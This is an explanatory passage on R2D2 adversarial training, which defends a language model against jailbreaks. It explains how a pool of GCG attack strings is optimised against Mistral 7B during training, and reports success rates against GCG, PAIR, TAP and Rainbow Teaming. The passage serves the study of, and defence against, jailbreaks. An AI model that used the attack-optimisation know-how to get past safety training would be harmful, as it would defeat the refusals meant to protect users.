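GCG takes about 20 minutes to build one attack on a 7-billion-parameter model. R2D2 updates eight attacks at each of 500 training steps, so building them from scratch would take about 1,300 hours on a single processor. The whole training run took 16 hours on eight processors, or 128 processor-hours. Mazeika and colleagues saved the time by keeping a pool of 180 attacks and improving them a little at a time. Each step works like this:

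1. Draw eight attacks from the pool.
2. Run five steps of GCG on each, against the current model.
3. Train the model on the improved attacks and on ordinary conversations.

Every 50 steps, 20% of the pool is reset to keep the attacks varied. Between resets, each attack gets about 11 search steps on average, so no single attack is very refined, but all of them adjust to the model as it changes.

If p is the probability that the model gives the harmful text, the training minimizes the sum of −log(1 − p), the negative log-probability of a fixed refusal, and the usual SFT loss on the conversations. The first term is 2.3 when p is 0.9 but only 0.01 when p is 0.01, so attacks that the model already resists contribute almost nothing to it.

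Mazeika and colleagues applied R2D2 to Mistral 7B. GCG then succeeded 5.9% of the time, compared with roughly a third against Llama 2-Chat 7B. GCG optimises its strings against the model under test, so this result, like Rainbow Teaming's 39%, comes from a new attack, and the gain clearly survived it. The model was also more robust than the corresponding chat model without R2D2 against every other attack they tried. Its average attack success rate was the third lowest of all the models, behind two versions of Llama 2-Chat.

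The improvement was smaller against attacks that work differently from GCG, including PAIR and TAP. Refreshing the attacks 500 times kept them up to date but didn't change what kind of attack they were. The model scored 6.0 on the MT-Bench conversation test, compared with 6.5 for Mistral's own chat version. MT-Bench doesn't measure whether a model refuses harmless requests. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that broad robustness may require training on several different kinds of attack.
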